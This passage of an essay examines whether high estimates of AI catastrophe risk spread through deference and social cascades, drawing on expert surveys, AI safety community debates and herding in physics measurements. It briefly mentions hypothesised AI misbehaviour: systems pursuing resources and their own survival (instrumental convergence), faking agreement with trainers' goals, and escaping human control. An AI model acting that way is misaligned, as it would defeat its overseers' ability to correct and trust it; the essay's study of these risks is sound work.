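This looks like deference within camps, but Rosenberg and colleagues think another explanation is more likely. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened that would probably persuade you too. A participant could therefore expect her views to change along with her peers' even if theirs never influence hers. The organisers say they could not separate these possibilities.

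### Current figures

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel that regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026. In that round the institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. It did not ask about extinction. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition of catastrophe, so its AI experts' medians can be compared with those from 2026.

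| By | AI experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026, slow progress | Experts, 2026, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The 2026 median for 2100 was slightly below the 2022 experts' figure, even though it assumed rapid progress and the 2022 figure made no assumption about progress. The two groups were made up of different people recruited in different ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that opinion didn't change. But it shows no sign of a wave of very high estimates among experts up to the early summer of 2026.

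People who lead organisations working on the problem give much higher figures. In February 2026, before a private gathering called the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. About a quarter gave 50% or more, and nine gave 70% or more.

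The question did not mention AI, so the answers include other dangers. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not necessarily consider bad. As with Christiano's two figures, much of a high estimate can come from outcomes other than extinction. Selection probably raised the average too, since most attendees had chosen to work on these dangers because they took them seriously.

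Even in this circle, therefore, only a minority give very high estimates. If everyone in it had copied a prominent pessimist, the median would be far above 25%. A smaller group might still have copied one.

### Did AI researchers' estimates rise with public attention?

The longest series of comparable figures comes from AI Impacts, a California research project. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues there surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

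The median probability that researchers gave the worst outcome was 5% in all three rounds of the survey, which had 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The third round took place in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news and Hinton and many other prominent researchers had publicly warned of extinction. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the date by which researchers collectively saw an even chance of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047. They revised their expectations of the technology after a year of startling progress, but the typical estimate of disaster did not change.

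This is fairly strong evidence against a cascade across the whole profession in 2023. But a median can stay the same while many answers change, especially when it falls on a popular round number. Suppose 40% of researchers answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer above it. Nearly a tenth of all researchers could move from below 5% to far above it, and the median would still be 5%. The fall in the mean makes such a hidden rise less likely. However, the 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the earlier ones, so some of the fall may reflect who was asked.

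The same series provides no evidence about 2026. A panel like the institute's, which repeatedly surveys its members, is more likely to detect a later surge.

### Familiarity with the arguments

If hearing the arguments for AI risk makes people worried, experts who know those arguments should be more worried. Severin Field tested part of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and ensuring their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

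Field found two broad views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. He concluded that people trying to explain AI safety should begin with its basic concepts, which assumes that familiarity leads to concern. The causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Familiarity and concern could also both come from a researcher's peers. A researcher who joins a worried group will pick up its vocabulary and perhaps its estimates, and might have adopted the estimates even without learning the vocabulary.

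The 2023 collaboration gives some reason to doubt that explanation alone would change estimates much. Its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments, and several named instrumental convergence as one of the other side's best points, yet their median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The unfamiliar experts in Field's survey may be easier to persuade than sceptics who had remained unconvinced after two rounds of persuasion, but a survey taken at one date can't show how they would react.

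Almost four-fifths of Field's experts agreed with a statement of concern, but only about a fifth knew one of the central ideas behind that concern, so some must have reached their view without it. They may have relied on colleagues' opinions or simply thought that any powerful technology deserves caution. Agreeing with the statement did not require any particular p(doom).

### How the wording changes the answer

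The Forecasting Research Institute ran the experiment in which the public's median estimate for extinction through AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The institute also asked about human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when participants answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they used the "1 in X" format and saw examples of rare events.

The drop from 5% is 5.9 units of log-odds, more than six times the gap between superforecasters and AI experts over AI extinction by 2100. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, nobody knows how much each contributed. Percentages may suggest that answers should lie between 1 and 99, so that a person who means "possible but very unlikely" writes 1% or 2%. The examples may have pushed answers the other way by making people think in terms of lottery odds. It isn't clear that either answer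 reflects what people really think.

Experts are more used to probabilities and often already have an estimate in mind, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But even an effect a sixth as large would be bigger than the disagreement that four months of debate failed to resolve. AI researchers' answers do change with the wording of a question. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked other researchers in the survey for the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but spelling out a cause apparently made it easier to imagine.

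Effects like these can look like social influence. Thousands of people who have never heard one another's estimates may all answer 5% because they are dividing 100% among five boxes and 5% seems suitably small for the last one. A pollster who switches from "1 in X" to percentages will record a sudden rise in estimated risk, even if nobody has become more worried. Survey materials can also carry real social influence. The tournament's organisers supplied earlier experts' figures, and a respondent who anchors on those figures is copying other experts, even without talking to colleagues.

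Wording can hide influence just as easily. Suppose people in a community copy a few confident people, and their typical estimate rises from 1% to 5% between two surveys. If the second survey uses a format that lowers answers by half a unit of base-10 log-odds, it will record 1.6%, hiding most of the increase.

High estimates may also spread through the way people express them. People who learn to talk about "my p(doom)" learn to express it as a percentage. If that format raises estimates, it could raise them across a community even if no member ever adopted another's number. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would need people new to the topic, half of whom first heard the risk discussed in percentages and half in odds.

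### What answers from one date can reveal

A profession-wide cascade should leave estimates bunched together, as in the experiment where students saw one another's guesses. Estimates in the tournament were widely spread. Excluding the few people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters and AI experts put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 between about one in a million and 37%. The highest superforecaster's estimate was around 100 billion times the lowest. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, which astonished many readers, would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

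A wide spread of estimates doesn't rule out local cascades, though. If the founders of ten organisations chose figures between 0.1% and 90%, and each founder's staff copied that founder's figure, a survey of everyone would find wide disagreement. An analyst might conclude that these people think for themselves. The analyst would have to know who works with whom to see the copying.

Clustered estimates are just as hard to interpret. The tournament's fifteen general existential-risk specialists gave more similar estimates than the other groups did, and their estimates for 2100 mostly varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. They may have influenced one another, read the same books, or entered the field because they already agreed.

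Repeating a survey reveals overall trends, but individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the 2023 collaboration, five sceptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds and four lowered theirs, while the median scarcely moved. The organisers could distinguish this from eleven people keeping the same estimates only because they followed the same individuals and asked for their reasons. A survey that draws a new sample each time can't show whether people changed their minds or were replaced by others with different views.

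Even within one survey, answers can depend on what respondents read beforehand. Before the 2026 summit, its organisers recommended several memos by well-known attendees, some of which urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that work. A critic saw an echo chamber, in which organisers circulate a view and then report it as the consensus of leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The published results, including the figures for extinction and disempowerment, don't show which memos each respondent had read before answering.

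## Deference and selection in the AI safety community

Surveys seldom record whom respondents listen to. Members of the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent an AI catastrophe) have written a good deal about this, mostly in essays and comment threads on their own forums. Many of these accounts are detailed and self-critical, but they are anecdotes. Nobody seems to have tracked people as they joined the community and measured how their risk estimates changed.

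### A closely connected field

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or through the rationalists, who want to improve human reasoning and gather around the website LessWrong. Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied the resulting community from outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that its recruiting and its production of knowledge reinforce each other.

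A student might first meet the case for AI doom in a university reading group, then get advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that steers people towards careers it considers important. The student might then join a training programme taught by established researchers and receive a grant from Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder. Each step is a reasonable way to enter a new field. But if four people who took this route all estimate a 50% chance of catastrophe, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently.

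Ahmed and her co-authors did not measure anyone's p(doom), so their study can't show that these connections raise estimates. Open Philanthropy has also rewarded dissent. Its 2023 essay contest invited challenges to its own views on AI, and one prize went to an essay arguing that AI systems were less than 1% likely, by default, to fake agreement with their trainers' goals.

### How far to trust Yudkowsky

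Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most obvious claim to deference. In the spring of 2022 he published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", written as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded that June with *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), which argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

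Most of the post concerns old forecasts. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario in which a few programmers in a basement build an AI that rewrites its own code and rapidly transforms the world. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. In Garfinkel's view, the arguments still had large gaps at that time. For example, they relied on a very sudden jump in AI abilities, which many researchers later stopped expecting.

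Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples, so they don't provide a success rate. They do show that Yudkowsky held a very high estimate long before there was much of a community to copy it from, so a cascade could explain how his figure spread but not how he arrived at it.

Garfinkel suspected that many people were more frightened of AI than they needed to be, partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky, either directly or through "deference cascades". He worried most about newcomers, who are inclined to trust well-known figures and may not know how much the experts disagree. In reflections added after the discussion, he pointed out that Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" had caused a great stir without containing any significant new arguments. He couldn't imagine the essay having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it.

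This is reasonable evidence that the author's name mattered, but it doesn't show how much anyone's estimate moved. An essay can upset readers without changing their estimates, and nobody recorded those estimates before and after they read it. Readers also learned that someone who had thought about the problem for so long had lost hope. A rational reader would have given that some weight, but Garfinkel complains that people gave it too much.

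Garfinkel also questioned whether pioneers deserve special trust, since overconfidence can lead someone to a conclusion early. If a hundred people look at the same weak evidence of a new danger, the first to warn of it will probably be someone unusually ready to draw dramatic conclusions, even if the danger turns out to be real. However, he conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's experience and originality against his bad forecasts, and that this left the post's central claim under-supported.

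The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Garfinkel's post that a mixed record comes with working on new questions, and that most people with cleaner records have made no bold claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that on this Yudkowsky deserved more of it than almost anyone. He added that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he found more compelling than anything in the post. If they moved because they deferred to Yudkowsky, however, their agreement is not independent evidence for his views.

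Garfinkel answered that a highly original thinker is not necessarily a reliable source of probabilities. He said that most people in the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, gave an example of why the number matters. Work to stop engineered pandemics from causing human extinction is only useful if AI doesn't kill everyone. Someone who accepts a 99.99% chance of AI doom should therefore value that work at a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without that risk, while someone who puts the chance below 50%, as Shah did, should value it at more than half.

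Shah had thought the 99.99% was Yudkowsky's estimate. When Ngo called some of Shah's numbers wild, Shah replied that he had heard the figure only second-hand, and he became less sure of it after learning that another member of the community doubted it. So even a leading researcher could work from an extreme estimate that its supposed author may never have given, although Shah did not adopt the figure himself and used it only to explain how far he disagreed.

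### Which arguments people hear

Newcomers who ignore the famous names and judge the arguments for themselves still depend on which arguments other people have developed. Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) gives this as one reason for distrusting very high estimates. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, put the chance of doom at about 10% and thought that 70% or 80% within our lifetimes was probably wrong.

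He argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has looked for arguments that it isn't. One of his fellow forecasters compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the case for it can look stronger than it is, even to a fair-minded reader. Likewise, a neuroscientist or engineer who hears the case for AI doom and thinks it is nonsense will usually go and do something else. If asked for objections on the spot, such people would probably give weak ones with well-known answers, but they might produce much better ones if they had to spend years on the subject.

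Sempere had heard committed believers say that each newcomer has their own reasons for rejecting the theory, and that they can win people over by addressing each person's objections individually. To see why this could mislead, suppose that an advocate knows five arguments for doom, each of which doubles the odds. Five sceptics start at 1%, and each knows a different argument against, which halves them. After talking to the advocate, each sceptic has five arguments for and one against:

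1/99 × 2⁵ ÷ 2 = 16/99

All five go home with an estimate of 14%. If they had met as a group, the ten arguments would have cancelled out and left them at 1%. None of them deferred to anyone. The theoretical models describe the same one-sided exchange of arguments, but here it arises simply because one side prepares and the other doesn't.

A commenter who defended high estimates replied that the field is old enough for the imbalance in effort to matter less. Even if ten times as much effort goes into finding reasons to worry, the thousandth argument is unlikely to change the overall assessment as much as the tenth did. Readers can also examine the existing arguments on both sides instead of wondering what everyone has missed. This reply is fair for general arguments but less convincing for objections that require specialist knowledge, because the specialists who might have raised them are the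 people who left. Sempere's colleague accepted that a one-sided literature doesn't show a view to be wrong, since defenders of evolution also compiled long lists of answers to creationists. He suggested looking instead at whether people tend to move towards one side as they learn more.

### Pressure and long chains of reasoning

Sempere also observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often become more worried about AI, which he took as a sign of social pressure. In his view, local leaders treat short timelines and high risk as the rational position, so newcomers have an incentive to be persuaded. He argued that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. At one social event he met someone who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%, despite having done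 badly on a test of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

Sempere based some of this on his experience at a rationality camp for young people, run at the time by the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills in workshops. He quotes a co-founder of the centre, who had since left, as saying that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people scared of AI and perhaps recruiting them. The commenter had been to two of these workshops and found neither dishonest. A camp instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from the centre after 2019 and tried to fix such problems. These are conflicting memories of particular events, and none includes a measured change in anyone's p(doom).

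People who move to the Bay Area also hear more arguments and meet more researchers, which could raise their estimates without any pressure. The commenter granted that there is some social distortion there but thought there was more in the opposite direction everywhere else. The idea that AI will kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and he had found it hard to take seriously until he had peers to discuss it with. If his experience is typical, social pressure outside the community holds estimates down, and moving to the Bay Area partly removes that pressure.

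Sempere's remaining worry was about long chains of reasoning. If doom requires six things to go wrong in turn, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the total is

0.8⁶ = 26%

But if there are six independent ways for doom to happen, each with a 20% chance, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%

Sempere leaned towards the first picture. He thought that AI causing a great disaster and that disaster killing everyone were separate steps, each needing its own probability. As he saw it, people in the Bay Area believed that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had shown that multiplying probabilities in this way was biased. Sempere felt pressure to treat the matter as settled rather than give Soares's argument only some weight. The commenter, who found Soares persuasive, agreed that nobody had made an ironclad case and that Sempere was right to resist anyone who claimed otherwise.

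Many arguments also concern what an arbitrarily powerful AI would do, and people then apply them to the systems of the next few decades. Sempere suggests asking how likely it is that the concepts in an argument are sound enough to support its conclusion, and what the risk would be if they aren't. Suppose an argument implies 80%, you see an even chance that its concepts hold up, and you would otherwise say 10%. Your estimate should be

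0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

Sempere's impression was that some of the most confident people skip this step. Skipping it would produce very high estimates even if nobody copied anyone else's, though a community that disapproved of the step would produce more of them.

He acknowledged that in his essay he was partly arguing against his own imperfect understanding of views that were common in one circle between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held. He also worried that his distrust of the community's arguments might have made him unable to learn from them.

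### Who joins and who leaves

Sceptics who leave the AI safety field change its membership as well as its arguments. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 have a p(doom) of 50% or more. A fifth of them go into safety work, as do 1% of the other researchers. The safety field then has 200 people with very high estimates and 90 with lower ones, so the share with very high estimates is 69%, compared with 10% of all researchers. If half of the 90 lose interest and leave, the share rises to 82%. Surveys taken before and after they left would suggest growing alarm, even though nobody had changed their mind.

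Real selection could be much weaker and still matter. At the 2026 summit of people who lead organisations in the field, about a quarter of respondents put the probability of human extinction or disempowerment at 50% or more. If a tenth of all researchers would say the same, they would only have to be three times as likely as other researchers to attend for their share to reach a quarter.

Sceptics who stay in the debate are also easy to miss, because someone who thinks the question is silly has little reason to put a number on it. People in the safety community, by contrast, commonly ask each other for their "p(doom)". Collections of published estimates therefore tend to contain too many high ones.

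This makes it hard to choose which experts to defer to. Garfinkel suggests that averaging the views of smart people who have thought about AI risk for a long time would be better than following Yudkowsky, but still far from ideal, partly because selection may have made that group too pessimistic. Years of studying AI risk make someone worth listening to, but also suggest that they were worried to begin with. Yet some people spend years on AI risk because they understood the evidence early. Selection explains why the average risk estimate is higher in the field than outside it, but doesn't show which average is closer to the truth.

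### Deference that lowers estimates

In the most detailed published accounts of deference, people describe lowering their risk estimates in response to other people's opinions. The table gives each person's estimate before and after this adjustment.

| Person | Before | After | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | more than 50% | 10–20% | at least 4 to 9 |
| Robins, 2026 | 42% | 17% | 3.5 |
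| Alexander, 2023 | 33% | 20–25% | 1.5 to 2 |

A career adviser at 80,000 Hours described the same habit in the comments under Sempere's essay, calling it deferring "at a discount". She found the arguments of very worried experts persuasive and arrived at a middling-to-high probability, then lowered it to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. Another commenter was suspicious of that number because hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%, and 5% may just be what people say when they mean that they can't rule out a catastrophe.

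In 2024 Hinton attributed his lower figure to other people's opinions, but he explained it differently a year later in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He placed himself between LeCun, who expects people to stay in control, and Yudkowsky, who is sure they won't, and called both positions extreme. He said the 10 to 20% was "just gut", based on the idea that people are still the ones making these systems and are pretty ingenious. The two explanations are compatible, since a gut feeling can reflect other people's opinions, but the evidence of deference in his case comes from a single remark.

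People who defer to Hinton will get different numbers depending on what they read. In September 2026 Axios gave only his 10 to 20% estimate, while the If Anyone Builds It website quotes only his "more than 50 percent". The first figure could lower the estimates of people who would otherwise say 40%, and the second could raise those of people who would otherwise say 5%.

These cases count against the claim that copying produced the highest estimates. Most people with an opinion on AI risk put it well below 50%, so someone at 90% who defers to people in general will lower their estimate. If everyone with a very high estimate did what Hinton said he had done, few such estimates would remain. The people who stay near 100% are, if anything, those who defer least. Yudkowsky has often warned against relying too much on other people's judgement, as Garfinkel acknowledges.

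Copying can still raise an estimate if people defer mainly to a worried minority. For example, someone whose own estimate is 10% might give half the weight, in log-odds, to other people's estimates. She would end up at 29% if those people were colleagues at 60%, but at 2% if they were superforecasters at 0.4%. Hinton deferred to everybody he knew and Robins deferred to superforecasters, but a new employee at a safety organisation may have neither group in mind.

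Some people defer in both directions. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a 15 to 20% chance of being right, and thought that deferring to Yudkowsky roughly cancelled out deferring to everyone who considers him totally wrong. Deference to people with higher estimates may also be common but underreported, because raising your estimate when your friends are alarmed sounds weak-minded, whereas lowering it out of respect for others sounds modest. People may also not notice that their friends' alarm has raised their estimate.

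### Reporting independent impressions

Effective altruists have a partial remedy for deference cascades, which the researcher Michael Aird set out in a 2021 post, "Independent impressions". He recommends that people keep their independent impression separate from their all-things-considered estimate, say which one they are giving, and share the independent impression when pooling opinions.

Suppose Anna's independent impression is 40%, while Ben's and Carla's are both 5%. Ben hears Anna's estimate, averages her log-odds with his own, and says 16%. Carla then averages Anna's 40%, Ben's 16% and her own 5% in the same way, and also gets 16%. Anna's impression has half the weight in Carla's answer. If Ben had reported his independent 5%, each person's impression would have had a third of the weight, and Carla would have got 11%.

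Ngo saw a further danger in how people choose experts. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, he argued that judging people by their past predictions favours those who say little and those who state their all-things-considered views. The community would then give increasing weight to people who were themselves deferring, and less to people who think for themselves in public.

The norm has drawbacks, though. For someone with unusual views, the independent impression is usually the more extreme of the two numbers. If everyone in Hinton's position published only that number, more very high estimates would circulate, and readers who missed the label would take them as advice. The adviser from 80,000 Hours noticed another problem, which is that if she marks down every estimate from the Bay Area, people there have a reason to exaggerate so that she ends up closer to what they believe. One person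 replied that the incentive could exist but didn't seem to be having any effect.

The norm also doesn't make impressions fully independent. Ben may have formed his 5% after reading the same essays as Carla, and neither can fully discount what they have absorbed from friends. Sempere hoped to learn what people conclude from working directly with the most advanced AI models, but noted that the safety community may already have influenced people in industry.

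### What agreement among connected experts is worth

In a 2001 paper on how laypeople should choose between experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once you know the guru's opinion, Goldman argued, it makes no difference whether he has ten followers or ten thousand. A follower's agreement is evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong. The odds should change by this factor:

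chance of agreeing if the guru is right ÷ chance of agreeing if the guru is wrong

For someone who always agrees, this is 1 ÷ 1, so the odds stay the same.

David Coady objected that followers choose whom to follow. If many sensible people have separately decided that someone is reliable, their trust is some evidence that the person is reliable. Jennifer Lackey similarly argued that experts can depend on a colleague for a belief and still take responsibility for it, by watching for signs that the colleague is unreliable or the belief is false.

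Goldman's ratio shows how much evidence such checking could provide. Suppose a researcher who hears a colleague's claim would accept it 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Even this quite gullible researcher's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 1.5. If ten such researchers check separately and all accept the claim, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 58, which would raise someone's estimate from 1% to 37%. If all ten check by reading the same list of answers to common objections, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one person's.

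So dependent agreement can be worth a lot or almost nothing. One way to express this is to ask how many fully independent experts would be as informative as the actual group. If n experts are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, the answer is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The correlation is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, where independent errors tend to cancel when you average many opinions, but shared errors remain however many people you add.

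| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are about as informative as three independent ones, and another 900 add almost nothing. Ten experts from different fields, with a correlation of only 0.1, are more informative than all thousand. This is why it hurts the debate when neuroscientists and engineers lose interest, whichever side they would have taken.

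Suppose you put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and one expert's warning would double your odds. If a hundred experts gave the same warning, and their errors followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.3 between any two experts, your estimate should rise to about 9%. If you mistook them for independent experts, the first ten warnings alone would raise it to 91%.

Nobody knows the value of r for AI risk. Measuring it requires knowing how far each expert's estimate is from the truth, and people who agree because they are all correct have no errors to correlate. The formula also applies to sceptics. If the errors of superforecasters, who tend to reason in similar ways, also have a correlation of 0.3, the 89 who took part in the 2022 tournament count as about three people.

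### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

The social origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. Most people learned from others that smoking causes cancer. Similarly, a researcher's 60% estimate of catastrophic AI risk could be correct even if it came entirely from her colleagues.

A cascade explanation can show that a researcher's estimate adds no evidence of its own. If she would have said 60% whether or not AI was dangerous, an outsider should ignore her figure and rely on the remaining evidence. That evidence could support 2%, but it could also support 60% if her colleagues had good reasons. A successful cascade explanation would therefore remove one argument for a very high p(doom) without providing an argument for a low one.

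Low estimates have social origins too. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He realised that he would probably have rejected it too had he gone to Harvard, which disturbed him because he still thought his reasons for accepting it were good. A Bay Area researcher who puts the risk at 60% and a former classmate who stayed in academia and puts it at 1% could each have the same thought about their own estimate. It should make both of them less confident, but it doesn't show whether either estimate should be higher or lower.

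In 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman asked his fellow mathematician Timothy Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Until then he had worried more about climate change, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI.

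Gowers used deference in the way Ngo recommended, letting other people's concern persuade him to study the question without adopting anyone's estimate of the risk. He didn't need a precise estimate to make that decision. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average.

Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers: the objections that occur to everyone, the standard answers, the replies to those answers, and so on. His own objections had been in the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He thinks this was probably because he had said little that could interest someone who already knew the answers.

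That conversation illustrates the mismatch that troubled Sempere, in which an intelligent newcomer with a few first thoughts faces someone who has spent decades preparing replies. Gowers compares his old position to that of climate deniers who repeat points that scientists answered long ago, and he may be right that his objections were bad. But an outsider who loses such an argument can't easily tell whether the other side is correct or has only had more practice. Gowers responded by reading more and working through the arguments in public, which is slow but lets other people check his reasons before adopting his opinion.

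## Records of expert estimates: how herding has been detected in other fields

Gowers can show people his reasoning, but nobody can yet check his worries, or anyone else's, against what AI does. Physics, climate science and stock analysis each have long records of people estimating the same quantities, and in some cases the right answer is now known. Researchers have searched these records for signs of herding. Economists use that word in several senses, but here it means reporting a figure closer to other people's than one's own information justifies.

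### Physical constants

In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil, but he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. His result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, according to *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, reprinted from 1986). The physicist Richard Feynman, quoted in *Hubble tensions* (2022), said that the next few published values were each a little higher than the last, until they settled down. If the later experimenters had ignored Millikan's result, their values should have been close to the true one from the start.

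Feynman gave no figures, but Henrion and Fischhoff tested whether published values of various constants scattered as widely as the experimenters' own error margins implied. Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the values were too far from the truth for all but one constant, which suggests overconfidence but not necessarily herding. The exception was the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should equal one if all the calibrations are correct. The experimenters knew to expect this value, and given their stated margins, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that their results would cluster so closely around it.

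The speed of light shows how a whole field can agree on a wrong number. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives these values:

| Year | Experimenters | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

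One test for excess agreement divides each value's distance from the group's weighted average by its stated margin, squares the results and adds them up. Four independent results with accurate margins should give a total of about 3. The four results from 1935 to 1941 give 0.13, and a total that low should occur only about 1% of the time. This slightly overstates the evidence for excess agreement, because Isaac chose these four to illustrate agreement, and two of them include a later correction that brought them closer together. Margins that were too wide would also produce a low total, but all four results were below the true value by between 1.2 and 3.1 times their margins, so the margins don't look too wide.

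The physicist Raymond Birge, who had recommended 299,776 km/s as the standard value for the speed of light in 1942, later reviewed eight results that six investigators had obtained by four different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as they should have. He attributed this to the way investigators correct their experiments. Any delicate experiment starts with many faults, he explained, and the investigator hunts for them until the result is close to the accepted value, then stops.

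The experimenters only check unexpected results harder than expected ones, without copying anyone's number. People who estimate p(doom) can do the same, as Robins did in 2025 when he looked for reasons to discount a result that seemed far too high. Someone whose friends all say 50% might be equally suspicious of a calculation that gave 3%.

Jeng describes a case in which a scientist's results were recorded both before and after he heard about a colleague's. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected a magnetic property of the electron, its g-factor, to equal 1, and they measured 1.02. The correct value is about 2. The American scientist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, closer to theirs than to the correct one.

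Physicists now guard against this with blind analysis, in which they add a secret offset to the data and remove it only after finishing their corrections. A group looking for quarks, particles with a third of the electron's charge, had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what they hoped for. When they analysed data blind, they got +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory.

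The accepted value for the speed of light stayed wrong until the 1940s, when engineers using radar to guide aircraft found that it gave them wrong distances. People who agree on a wrong p(doom) won't get a similar correction, or at least not in time to act on it.

A test for excess agreement can also mislead if the results share data. *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (2011) examined 23 recent results based on exploding stars. Only two were more than one standard error from the reference value, when about seven should have been. However, four of the 23 were estimates of dark energy that came from just two research groups, and the paper treats the pattern as a warning rather than proof of bias.

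### A range that stayed put

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept the resulting range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in its major reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001.

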